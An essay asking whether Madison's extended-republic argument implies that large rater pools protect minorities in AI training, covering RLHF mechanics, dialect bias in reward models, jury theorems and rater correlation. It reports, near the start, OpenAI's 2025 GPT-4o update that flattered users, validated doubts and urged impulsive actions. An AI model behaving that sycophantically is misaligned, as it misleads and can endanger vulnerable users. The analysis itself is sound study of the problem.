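# Madison's extended republic argument and whether large rater pools protect minorities in AI training

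## Madison's argument and how AI systems learn from many raters

Madison's extended republic argument holds that a large and varied republic is safer for minorities than a small one. James Madison made it in *The Federalist 10*, an essay published in November 1787 during the campaign to ratify the US Constitution. He argued that a majority bent on violating other people's rights is less likely to form in a large republic, and less able to act if it does form.

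Companies train chatbots partly on the judgments of thousands of hired workers and the reactions of many ordinary users, pushing each model towards answers those people approve of. Anyone whose needs differ from those of most raters is something like an outvoted citizen. The question is whether a large pool of raters protects that person too, or whether Madison's reasons depended on features of a republic that the pool lacks.

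OpenAI ran into a version of this in April 2025, when it updated GPT‑4o, a model that ChatGPT ran on at the time. One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had launched the update because a small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout ended, and later listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among the safety concerns. The clicks were probably one of several causes, since OpenAI's early assessment was that a number of changes had combined to produce the problem. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already conceded that it focused too much on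 short-term feedback.

Most people who approve a flattering answer lose little by it, but someone in a crisis can be badly harmed when the model endorses their worst ideas. OpenAI gave no figures on who was harmed, so the idea that most users were content while a few were in danger is an inference from the risks it listed. Still, it is not obvious that testing on ten times as many users would have changed the result.

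### The argument of Federalist No. 10

Madison was writing against the respected doctrine of the French political philosopher Montesquieu, who had taught that a republic lasts only on a small territory, where citizens can see the public interest more easily and abuses spread less far. Five weeks before Madison's essay, an opponent of the Constitution who signed himself Brutus quoted Montesquieu on this in another New York newspaper. *Brutus and Publius on the Nature of the Union*, from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution at the University of Wisconsin, reprints the two essays side by side. Brutus held that the people of a republic should have similar manners, sentiments and interests. In a country as mixed as the United States, he thought, representatives of one part would constantly work against those of another, and the public good would suffer. He also complained that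 the people of Georgia and New Hampshire would not know one another's minds and so could never combine to remove bad rulers. Madison accepted much of this description but disagreed that it described a weakness.

Madison starts by defining a faction as a number of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, who are "united and actuated by some common impulse of passion, or of interest" that runs against other citizens' rights or the lasting interests of the whole community. People who agree with one another and harm nobody are therefore not a faction, however many they are, and neither is a crowd that does harm without a common motive.

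Madison considers two ways of removing the causes of faction. A government could abolish liberty, which factions need to exist, but he compares this to abolishing air because it feeds fire. Or it could give every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests, which he thinks impossible. People reason badly and in their own favour, so they will disagree if they are free. They also differ in their ability to acquire property. Madison regards protecting those abilities as the first task of government, so he expects differences in wealth to last and to produce differences in outlook. Religion, ambitious leaders and trivial distinctions also divide people, but he thinks the most common and durable source of faction is the unequal distribution of property, which will keep creditors and debtors, for example, wanting different laws.

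This does more damage because interested parties, rather than impartial judges, make the laws. A law about private debts is in effect a case between creditors and debtors, and whichever side has more votes decides it. When a legislature sets taxes, the larger group saves a shilling for every shilling it shifts onto the smaller. Wise statesmen might settle such conflicts fairly, but Madison does not expect them always to be in office. So he gives up on removing the causes of faction and looks for a way to control its effects.

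The danger a faction poses depends on whether it has a majority. A minority faction can obstruct the government and throw society into turmoil, but the majority defeats its plans by vote. A majority faction can use the vote to sacrifice everyone else, so this is the real problem. Madison adds that any solution must preserve popular government, which rules out taking power away from majorities altogether.

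Madison sees only two ways to stop a majority faction. Either a majority must not share the same passion or interest at the same time, or its numbers and scattered situation must keep it from carrying out its schemes together. Such a majority needs what he calls concert, meaning that people with a shared aim find one another and act in unison. He does not rely on conscience, because he thinks moral and religious motives restrain individuals poorly and restrain a group less as it grows, which is when restraint matters most.

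A small society whose citizens meet and govern in person offers neither kind of protection, because a majority will nearly always share a common passion and the assembly brings that majority together. A republic, which Madison defines as government through elected representatives, can do better, and he claims that a large republic has three safeguards to a greater degree than a small one.

Madison first considers the quality of representatives as a safeguard. Election passes public opinion through a chosen body, whose members may see the common interest more clearly than the public would. He admits they may also betray it, so he asks which size of republic is likelier to choose well. He favors the large one partly because seats increase more slowly than population. An assembly needs enough members to prevent a few from plotting together, but not so many that it becomes confused. For example,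 suppose a republic of 60,000 people elects 60 representatives and a republic of 3 million elects 300. The small republic has one seat for every 1,000 people and the large one has one for every 10,000, so if suitable people are equally common in both, the large republic has more of them to choose from for each seat. Madison adds that candidates who must win over more voters will find it harder to succeed through the usual electoral trickery. But if each representative has too many voters, he warns, representatives will no longer know their local circumstances.

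Madison says that the greater number of citizens and extent of territory matter more than representation. He argues that a larger republic takes in a greater variety of parties and interests, which makes it less likely that a majority of the whole will share a motive to invade other people's rights. The argument depends on the step from size to variety, because enlarging a republic breaks up majorities only where the local majorities differ from place to place. If 60 per cent of the voters in each of ten equal-sized towns share an interest peculiar to their town, every town has a majority that could oppress its neighbours, but in a union of all ten, none of these interests is shared by more than 6 per cent of voters. If the 60 per cent in every town are instead debtors who want their debts abolished, the union also has a debtor majority of 60 per cent.

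Madison asserts that a faction that takes over one part of the country will usually fail to take over the whole. A religious sect may dominate one region, but many sects are spread across the country, and a "rage for paper money" or for abolishing debts is less likely to take hold of the whole Union than of one state. The religious example is convincing, but the debt example is weaker, because every state had debtors and Madison has just named property as the most durable source of faction.

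If a majority does share an unjust motive, the remaining safeguard is the difficulty its members have in discovering how many they are and acting together. Both get harder as their numbers and the distances between them grow. Madison adds that people who know their purpose is dishonourable distrust one another, and that this distrust checks communication more as the plan requires more people. Brutus had complained of the same obstacle that Madison treats as a safeguard. Distance hampers a just majority as well as an unjust one, and distrust is the only reason Madison gives for thinking that the unjust one suffers more.

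### How many judgments become one model

The usual method for training AI systems on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that has already learned to write fluent text from a very large collection of documents. Developers want the model to give good answers but have no formula for one, and people find it much easier to recognise an acceptable answer than to define it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats data on people's preferences as a substitute for the missing formula.

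To learn from raters, the model first writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. In this report, a rater is anyone whose judgment of an AI output goes into training, and the rater pool is everyone who contributes to a dataset.

The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. They usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, this formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 0.4 means about 60 per cent, and a lead of 2 means about 88 per cent. The developers adjust the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The standard formula does not include who made each choice, so it treats disagreement between raters as noise around one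 common score.

Next the developers train the language model towards high scores, while a penalty keeps it from changing too much. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to this process, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) call the setting that governs this balance the tilt strength, written β. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score). Suppose the untrained model gives answers A and B equally often, and A's score is 0.4 higher. With β at 1, the trained model gives A about 60 per cent of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who would pick it. With β at 10, it gives A about 98 per cent of the time.

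Real training is more complicated than this. OpenAI, for example, combines several reward signals and has to choose their relative weights. According to OpenAI's account of April 2025, new signals weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Some developers also use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The raters' choices shape the result in either case.

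Training produces one model, which everybody gets by default. Companies adapt their products to particular users to varying degrees, but the underlying judgments about what makes a good answer come from the common pool of raters. This is a more complete union than the one Madison defended. The Constitution left local and particular interests to the state legislatures, and he counted that division among its merits. People in a small group who dislike the pool's choices have no equivalent of a state legislature to turn to, though they can sometimes switch to another company's product.

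### Hired raters and ordinary users

Two quite different groups of people supply the judgments, and one of them is paid. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, engages workers through data-work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies. Outsiders know little about who such workers are. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejected Dialects* that, for most reward datasets, the evidence on who did the labelling is limited to some documentation of open datasets, a few technical reports and general surveys of crowd work.

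The other raters are users, who may not think of themselves as rating anything. A thumbs-up is a deliberate rating, but AI systems can also learn from ordinary use. The code editor Cursor has a Tab feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and which they ignore or reject. The service handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into reward signals and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. No hired workforce produces judgments on that scale. But a hired rater typically judges an answer to somebody else's question under written instructions, while a user judges the answer to their own question by whatever standard they like.

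The purpose of the raters' judgments also matters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review, provide independent evidence about some fact, or hold authority over what the model should do. Madison's citizens hold authority. A hired rater who applies a company's guidelines is closer to an extension of the company, and if a majority of such raters mark down a group's way of speaking because the guidelines require it, the people who wrote the guidelines are responsible. Raters who provide evidence can be wrong together, which is more an error than an act of oppression. The people affected may not notice the difference, but it changes where to look for a remedy and is a reason not to treat every rater pool as an electorate.

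### What would count as a faction among raters

By Madison's definition, a faction among raters is a group that shares a preference that would harm other people if satisfied. It is a majority faction if it includes more than half of the raters whose judgments decide the outcome. Most of what a majority of raters prefers is not factional in this sense. If most of them like bullet points or a cheerful tone, people who would rather read plain paragraphs are outvoted and somewhat annoyed, but no one's rights are affected.

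The closest published evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *EvalTree* (2025), a paper on finding the weaknesses of language models, looked at the votes in which a moderation tool flagged one answer as toxic and the other as clean. The clean answer was often a refusal. Voters preferred the toxic answer in 50.89 per cent of these pairs and the clean answer in 28.02 per cent, and the rest were ties.

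*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2026) reached a similar finding using a method that extracts readable descriptions of what a preference dataset rewards. Visitors to the site tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, and relabelling the harmful examples produced safety gains of 37 per cent without reducing general performance. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that people in ordinary chat logs also praised a model for not refusing improper requests, sometimes to coax it into harmful tasks. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of the responses in those logs, so people may have few opportunities to reward a model for not refusing.

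How much a vote against a refusal resembles faction depends on the request. Some refusals are silly, and voting against them harms nobody. But when a voter asks for abuse aimed at some group and rewards the model that supplies it, the voter gets what they wanted and the harm falls on other people. A moderation tool's flag does not distinguish these cases. The votes show that a majority of raters can share a preference that is bad for outsiders, but not how often outsiders are harmed.

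Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, against the mainstream variety that they call White Mainstream English. They used rules to translate an existing set of comparisons into African American Language, then checked how often each reward model still scored the preferred answer higher. All 17 did worse on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The reward models also gave higher scores to mainstream English answers when the request itself was in African American Language, so a chatbot trained on those scores would learn to steer speakers away from their own variety. Results were mixed on pairs that people had written or translated themselves, with slightly more reward models favouring the African American Language version than the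 mainstream one. Those texts were mostly social media posts with no request attached, unlike the text reward models normally score, so this second test is imperfect too.

Even if the harm is real, a faction may not have caused it, because nobody has shown that the raters shared a common impulse. Raters who find the dialect offensive could have produced the harm, and the paper cites earlier work on hate-speech labelling in which annotators' attitudes affected their judgments. But the preference data also contain very little African American Language, which the paper offers as a partial explanation, and a reward model trained on scarce examples will handle them badly even if no rater is prejudiced. Madison's argument is about majorities that share an aim, so it has less to offer a group that is harmed because hardly anyone thought to include it.

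Scores alone rarely show which of these has happened, because a reward model starts from a language model that has already picked up plenty of prejudice from its training text before any rater sees it. The scores also don't always disfavor the groups one would expect. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with opinion surveys and found that they ranked demographic groups in a fairly similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South who had less formal education. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that leading reward models preferred sentences that went against racial and religious stereotypes but preferred the stereotyped version for gender and occupation. These tendencies nearly cancelled in the average, so a single bias score would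 have hidden both. Anyone who claims to have found a faction in a rater pool therefore needs to identify the preference and the people it harms, and give some evidence that raters hold it.

### Where each safeguard would have to work

Variety of interests would have to enter through the rater pool, when a company decides whom to recruit or which users' clicks to keep. As in the example of the ten towns, adding ten thousand raters with the same leanings as the first ten thousand leaves the majority unchanged. Raters with different leanings help only if their views differ on the questions where the harm arises. Fitting the reward model also has to preserve this variety, because it can reduce even a very mixed pool's ratings to a single score.

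Madison argued that a large republic makes it hard for scattered people who share an unjust aim to find one another and act together to pass a law. This difficulty would protect minorities in AI training only if raters had to coordinate before their shared judgments could shape the dataset. Raters mostly work alone and never meet, but they don't need to coordinate because the company collects their judgments and adds them up.

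In AI training, the counterparts of Madison's representatives are the people a developer chooses to judge on others' behalf, including hired raters, the people who write their guidelines, and the staff who examine a model before release. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that an updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the approval of users who had tried the update, and sided with the users.

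## Whether large republics have protected minorities

Madison predicted that variety, distance and chosen representatives would protect minorities in a large republic, and two centuries of American politics offer some evidence on whether they did. If these safeguards failed there, there is no reason to expect weaker versions of them to work among raters. If they succeeded, it matters which of the three was responsible, because a rater pool can copy only some features of a republic.

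### How Madison arrived at the argument

In April 1787, before the Constitutional Convention, Madison wrote a memorandum, *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, that tried to explain why state legislatures kept passing unjust laws. He first blamed the legislators, most of whom he thought sought office out of ambition or personal interest and were good at passing off selfish measures as the public good. But he thought the people themselves were a worse cause, because the majority ultimately makes the law in a republic and very little restrains it. He argued that people forget that honesty is the best policy, and that concern for reputation does not help when the majority's own opinion sets the standard. For example, he doubted that any Rhode Island assemblyman had ever cared how his state's paper money looked to people in France. He also argued that religion can motivate oppression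 as well as restrain it.

He then imagined three people whose interests depend on one another's votes, where two have an interest opposed to the rights of the third. He thought no prudent person would want to be the third. Madison saw no reason to think that 2,000 people would treat 1,000 any better. As in the example of the ten towns, a larger population protects nobody if the proportions stay the same. The memorandum already gave his two main reasons for expecting a larger republic to help, which were that interests would be more varied and that people would find it harder to act together.

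Madison repeated the argument that October in a letter, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He conceded that the defenders of small democracies would be right if all citizens had the same interests, since the majority's interest would then be the minority's too. He also argued that a republic can be too large, because its citizens then cannot easily combine against officials who oppress them, a danger Brutus had raised in print about a week earlier. The argument therefore holds only for republics of moderate size, but Madison did not give Jefferson a specific upper limit.

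*Federalist* #51, from February 1788, compares two ways of protecting a minority. A society can create a power independent of the majority, such as a hereditary ruler, or include so many kinds of citizens that an unjust majority becomes very unlikely. Madison thought the first unreliable because the ruler might side with the majority or turn on everyone. He compared the second to religious freedom, which he thought safest where there are many sects. He wrote that people's safety depends on the number of interests and sects, which "may be presumed to depend" on the size of the country and its population. His argument from size to variety rests on that presumption. He concluded that in the United States a majority could seldom form except around justice and the general good.

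### Which majorities are unjust

The political scientist Robert Dahl published the best-known criticism of this reasoning in 1956. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory, Expanded Edition* (2013), he restates Madison's reasoning as definitions and hypotheses, beginning with the claim that any person or group will tyrannise over others unless restrained from outside. Dahl takes tyranny to mean any severe deprivation of a natural right, which he thinks fits Madison's reasoning better than Madison's own definition. But Madison's contemporaries agreed about natural rights only in the abstract, and Dahl knows of no follower of Madison who explained satisfactorily how severe a deprivation must be to count as tyranny.

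Nobody can count unjust majorities without a way to recognise one. Madison treated paper money laws as obviously unjust because they let debtors repay in notes worth less than what they had borrowed. But a farmer about to lose his land because he lacked coin could have called the same laws fair relief.

Carey (1995), in *Majority Rule and the Extended Republic Theory of James Madison*, replies that Madison believed justice exists independently of what any majority wants, and that critics who deny this reject his premise without finding a flaw in his reasoning. This is a fair defence of Madison's consistency, but it doesn't help anyone apply the theory, since people who believe in objective justice can still disagree about whether paper money is just.

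Madison's rule that nobody should be a judge in his own cause is more useful here, because an observer can check whether a majority voted itself a benefit at other people's expense without first agreeing on a full list of rights. Debtors who cancel their own debts break this rule. But a majority that persecutes people out of contempt may gain nothing from it, so the rule would not cover some of the worst cases.

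Dahl's other complaint is that the founders worried too little about powerful minorities. In *The Federalist 10*, Madison relied on the vote to defeat minority factions. He had been less confident a few months earlier in his April memorandum, where he observed that a third of the population could conquer the other two thirds if it had the military skill and the money. He added that republican theory was "still more fallacious" where slavery existed. He evidently knew that voting could not always defeat a minority faction, but he left these cases out of *The Federalist 10*.

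Dahl (2005), in *James Madison*, argues that experience of the new government changed Madison's mind, and that he came to see a minority as the greatest threat and to believe that majorities must be allowed to prevail. Dahl had proposed a different account of democracy, polyarchy, but *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, a later essay on Dahl's book, argues that polyarchy's moral basis is still Madisonian, since both men mainly wanted to stop anyone from ruling others unchecked.

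Madison and Dahl disagreed about what keeps a majority in check. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of old student notes that comes with a warning not to rely on it, reports that Dahl thought a large country can still produce a stable majority, and that shared norms protect minorities better than constitutional rules do. If that is right, a large republic might treat its minorities well for reasons that have little to do with its size.

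### Why size would stop only unjust majorities

A variety of interests, like distance, should hinder just majorities as well as unjust ones. Carey raises this problem and answers that most people have no stake in most issues. When creditors and debtors quarrel, for example, he expects enough uninvolved legislators to decide the outcome, judging the two sides much as a jury would. A larger republic has more interests, so any one quarrel involves a smaller share of the population and leaves a larger share to judge it. A just proposal can persuade these people, but they gain nothing from an unjust one. This explains how Madison could reject a minority veto and still expect most majorities to be just.

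Carey thinks this works only if the government does fairly little. Once it hands out benefits widely, he argues, every group gets drawn into trading votes and few uninvolved people remain. This fits his dislike of the New Deal, and readers who do not share it may doubt that active government is the main problem. A deeper difficulty is that he assumes the uninvolved will judge by the community's accepted norms. If those norms are already hostile to a minority, the uninvolved are unlikely to do much to protect it.

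National parties weaken the protection that Madison expected from distance. *Madison v. Hamilton* (Sheehan 2004) describes how, by 1791 and 1792, Madison was leading the intellectual defence of the republican opposition to Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury secretary, over the national debt and a national bank. That opposition grew into one of the first national parties. A party finds people who agree, shows them how numerous they are and gets them to vote together, which distance was supposed to prevent. Dahl reports that Madison came to think, with good reason, that the majority had to organise a party to protect its rights against minority factions, but an unjust majority can use a party just as well.

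Madison's defenders can reply that a national party has to compromise because it must please many different groups. But compromise does not guarantee justice. Carey points out that a bargain between two factions is unlikely to serve the common good. The members of a coalition may also give one partner what it wants because people outside the coalition will bear the burden.

### Slavery, segregation and Chinese exclusion

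Slavery only partly fits Madison's argument. Southern states defended it while opposition grew in other parts of the Union, but in 1860 enslaved people made up more than half the population of both South Carolina and Mississippi, so in those states a free minority was oppressing the majority. Enslaved people could not vote, so a check on majorities of voters could not protect them.

The national government also helped sustain slavery. The Constitution gave slave states extra seats in the House of Representatives by counting three fifths of their enslaved population, a provision that Dahl says Madison actively supported. In the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, Congress required officials in free states to help slaveholders recover people who had escaped. Opponents of slavery within the Union eventually ended it, but they did so by winning a civil war, which is poor evidence that variety makes a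 republic safe for minorities.

Segregation offers better support for Madison's argument. From the late nineteenth century, southern states separated Black people from white people by law and kept most of them from voting. Congress acted against both practices with the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Many members who voted for these laws came from states without such systems, so they resembled Carey's uninvolved jury. They overrode local majorities, as Madison would have hoped.

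But the protection came very late. The Supreme Court approved segregation in 1896, and southern senators blocked civil rights bills for decades with filibusters. The division of power between the states and the Union contributed to the delay. In April 1787, Madison believed that rights would be insecure until the national government could check unjust state laws, but the Convention rejected his proposal for a national veto over them. The variety of interests in a large republic can restrain only national decisions, and for most of American history the country left decisions about civil rights to the states.

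The Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 is harder to excuse on those grounds, because Congress itself passed it. The act barred Chinese labourers from entering the country for ten years. Congress later renewed the ban, made it indefinite and repealed it only in 1943. Hostility to Chinese immigrants was strongest on the West Coast, so it was the kind of local passion that Madison had expected the Union to contain.

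Enlarging the electorate probably made things worse for Chinese residents in one respect. In 1880 they made up about 9 per cent of California's population but only about 0.2 per cent of the nation's. They could not become citizens, and few members of Congress outside the West had any reason to think about them. Historians often explain the Chinese Exclusion Act partly by the parties' competition for western votes in close national elections. If so, uninvolved legislators sided with the faction because doing so gained them something and did little harm to their own constituents. Madison did not allow for how little the rest of a large republic could lose by trading away a small group's rights.

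Madison's claim is about tendencies, so these cases do not refute it. Teaching American History, a site for schoolteachers, defends him in its *Federalist 51* by saying that majorities in a large republic will "less often be unjust", though they will not always be just. Testing this requires comparing how often large and small republics mistreat their minorities. Dahl holds that later experience contradicts Madison's conjecture that increased size reduces the danger of faction. Such comparisons need care, though, because small countries differ from large ones in wealth, history and how mixed their people are. A small country may have a clean record because it had hardly any minorities to oppress.

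### What ballot measures can test

Researchers can count the results of many American ballot measures on minority rights. Todd Donovan, a political scientist, notes that direct popular voting on legislation is rare in most established democracies but normal in several American states, where citizens can propose laws through initiatives. *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* includes among its examples California votes to repeal fair access to housing and to bar illegal immigrants from public services. California was already the most populous state, and a diverse one, when its voters passed the housing measure in 1964.

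Gamble (1997), in *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, studied more than three decades of initiatives. She hypothesized that direct democracy promotes majority tyranny because it removes the filtering that representatives provide. According to *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?*, she found that initiatives restricting minorities' civil rights passed at a much higher rate than the initiatives she compared them with. This is some evidence that voters are willing to use initiatives against minorities. But sponsors choose which initiatives to put forward and where, so the high pass rate may partly reflect their skill at choosing ones likely to pass.

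In *Minorities and Direct Legislation* (2002), Hajnal, Gerber and Louch reported findings contrary to her conclusion, but they could not test the outcomes for gay or Native American voters. This gap is important because some of the best-known measures targeted gay people.

A pass rate also does not show what legislators would have done with the same proposals. *Bypassing the Representational Filter* (2021) addresses this by comparing anti-minority proposals in states that have direct democracy with similar proposals in states that do not. This is a fairer test than counting successful initiatives, although the two groups of states may differ in other ways.

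This evidence bears mostly on Madison's claim about representatives. Gamble's comparison holds neither size nor diversity fixed, and comparisons of states with and without direct democracy test the effect of who decides, not of population. To test the effect of size, researchers would have to compare votes on similar proposals in small and large places, and even then the result could be misleading.

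Suppose that 45 per cent of a country's voters would restrict a minority's rights, and that they are scattered at random. A village of 11 voters has about a 37 per cent chance of containing a hostile majority. The chance falls to about 16 per cent in a town of 101 voters and below 0.1 per cent in a town of 1,001. Small places would therefore pass more hostile measures even if large places had no greater variety of interests, because chance differences in who lives where average out in larger populations. If 55 per cent of voters were hostile instead, the chance would rise with size, from about 63 per cent in the village to more than 99.9 per cent in the largest town. To find out whether variety protects minorities, researchers would have to measure variety separately and compare places of similar size.

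A larger electorate is sometimes more hostile to a minority than a smaller one, as in Colorado. Denver, Boulder and Aspen had passed ordinances protecting gay people from discrimination, and in 1992 the state's voters approved a constitutional amendment that cancelled those protections and forbade new ones. The US Supreme Court struck the amendment down in 1996. *Madison and Majority Factions* (2013) observes that scholars of the founding have generally considered it the courts' job to police the line between majority rule and individual rights. But Carey finds that *The Federalist 10* does not mention constitutional institutions as barriers to a factious majority, and judges with life tenure are closer to the independent power that Madison thought unreliable.

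## What adding more raters changes and what it leaves alone

In the ballot example, chance majorities became rarer as towns grew, and a large group of raters averages out chance in the same way. Whether this helps a minority depends on what the developer increases. "More raters" can mean a larger pool, a larger panel (the people who judge the same item, such as one comment or one pair of answers), or more ratings in total because each person judges more items, which adds no raters.

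### Pool, panel and workload

Two public datasets show how much a rater pool (everyone who rated anything in the dataset) can differ in size from a panel (the people who rated one item). *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) uses both to study how many ratings a reliable test needs. In DICES 350, 123 raters each judged the safety of all 350 conversations, so the panel is as large as the pool. A Stanford dataset on toxic language has 17,280 raters for 107,620 social media comments, with the same people judging each batch of 20. Its pool is 140 times as large, but DICES is more useful for learning how people split over a single item, because more people rated each one. Pandita and colleagues say that most evaluations use only three to five raters per item.

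A larger pool doesn't help a small group on any one item if the panel stays the same size. Suppose one rater in ten belongs to a group that sees some requests differently, and the developer assigns raters at random to panels of five. About 59 per cent of panels will have no one from the group, whether the pool has a thousand raters or a million. With panels of 15, only about 21 per cent will miss the group. But if the developer goes by each panel's majority, larger panels make the group less likely to decide the result. Its members form the majority in nearly 1 per cent of panels of five and in about one in 30,000 panels of 15.

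The number of items each person judges matters because one odd answer could be a sincere opinion or a careless click. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), a paper on evaluating systems that handle matters of opinion, points out that modelling one person's views takes enough judgments from that person. But many judgments from a few people can look like more evidence than they are. Using the Stanford data, Pandita and colleagues simulated a contest between a model and a deliberately worsened copy. The same people had judged a whole batch of items, and by four of the eight measures, 500 ratings were enough to tell the two models apart when the simulation ignored this, but 2,500 were needed when it took this into account.

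A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more raters per item, and studies differ on which is better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared one rating on each document with two ratings on half as many documents, and found that the single ratings ranked systems more consistently. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that results can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 responses per item. The first comparison stopped at two ratings per document, so it provides little evidence about panels of 100.

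Single ratings may be the best use of a budget for finding out which system people prefer on average, but they cannot show that people disagree about a particular item. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) measured how much of raters' disagreement follows group lines. It found that about 20 raters per item, at least four times the usual panel, gave a reasonably reliable answer and that further raters added little. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests a cheaper plan, which is to assign more raters to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to items with a strong consensus. However, the paper's models often underestimated how opposed people were on the most divisive items, so the plan could leave too few raters where a minority most needs them.

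### Why a theorem about juries does not help

The usual reason for trusting large groups is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the theorem, if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and members make mistakes independently, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

Adding raters to cancel out individual errors suits a panel that checks whether a chatbot gave the correct date for a battle, but not raters choosing between a refusal and an abusive joke, because those who want the joke are not mistaken about what they want. Coyne similarly thinks a developer can defend reducing a panel's votes to one majority answer on questions of objective fact, but should keep the proportions when trying to learn what a community prefers, since the split is part of what the developer is trying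 to find out.

The theorem has been extended to groups whose members want different things. Miller (1994) considers this variant more relevant to politics in *Individual Errors and Collective Performance*. In such a group, though, a vote is reliable only in the sense that it reliably picks what suits the majority. If the majority wants something that harms others, a more reliable vote makes that harm more likely.

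### Blocs that may share a motive

This reference's own toy model illustrates what size does when preferences conflict. Suppose a population is divided into equal blocs whose members think alike. Each bloc has a 40 per cent chance, independent of the others, of sharing a motive to mistreat one particular minority. With three blocs, the probability that at least two share the motive, and so form a majority, is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for more blocs, for a 60 per cent chance, and for a case in which a common cause sometimes moves every bloc at once.

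| Number of blocs | Risk if each bloc is 40% likely to share the motive | Risk if each is 60% likely | Risk at 40% with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 37% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% | 29% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | 13% |

As with the voters in the towns, a larger number makes the side favored by more than half the population more likely to win. If most blocs are inclined to mistreat a minority, that minority would be safer with three blocs than with 101, because a small group is more likely to have, by chance, a majority that isn't so inclined.

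The model does not depend on how many people there are, so adding people to existing blocs changes nothing. In the model's terms, Madison expected a larger republic to bring in new blocs with different motives from the old ones.

For example, suppose a population starts with three blocs that are each 60 per cent likely to share the motive, so the risk of an oppressive majority is 65 per cent. If eight more blocs join that are equally likely to share it, the risk rises to 75 per cent. If the eight newcomers are each only 20 per cent likely to share it, the risk falls to about 7 per cent, so Madison's argument works only in the second case.

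In the last column, there is a 30 per cent chance that a common cause moves all the blocs together, so that either all of them share the motive or none does. Otherwise they are independent, as before. When they move together, there is a 40 per cent chance that they all share the motive, which adds 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points, to the risk however many blocs there are. The risk with 101 blocs is therefore about 13 per cent, rather than the 2 per cent for independent blocs, and with a million blocs it would still be 12 per cent.

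Raters' judgments can share a cause even if the raters never talk to one another. They may all have read the same guidelines, for instance, or grown up with the same prejudice. Condorcet's theorem faces the same problem. *Jury Theorems*, a survey of such results, calls the basic independence assumption "highly problematic" even for voters who never communicate.

Unlike the blocs in this model, real blocs differ in size, and their members disagree among themselves. The model also leaves out bargaining, which lets politicians assemble a majority for a measure that only a minority wants. Raters who judge alone have little opportunity to bargain, so this omission matters less for them than for a legislature.

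### What a correlated pool is worth

Raters usually lean slightly the same way. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if one rater's answer doesn't help predict another's and 1 if their answers always match.

Suppose every rater's answer has the same variance, σ², and every pair of raters has the same correlation. The variance of an average measures how much it would change if the company recruited a fresh pool. For n raters it is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The first part is what independent raters would give, and the second part grows with n because each rater shares something with every other. The average of m independent raters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

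m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of raters is how many independent raters would provide as much information as the correlated pool. Even a small correlation can cancel most of the benefit of a very large pool. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, ten raters count as about 5.3, a hundred as about 9.2, and a thousand as about 9.9. Adding more raters never raises the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case. If the public were evenly split on a question, the share in a pool of a thousand raters with a correlation of 0.1 would typically be off by about 16 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 points if the raters were independent.

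Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to AI models, which developers increasingly use as judges in place of people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Going from five judges to nine added only 0.22 of an independent judge. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would have done so on less than one.

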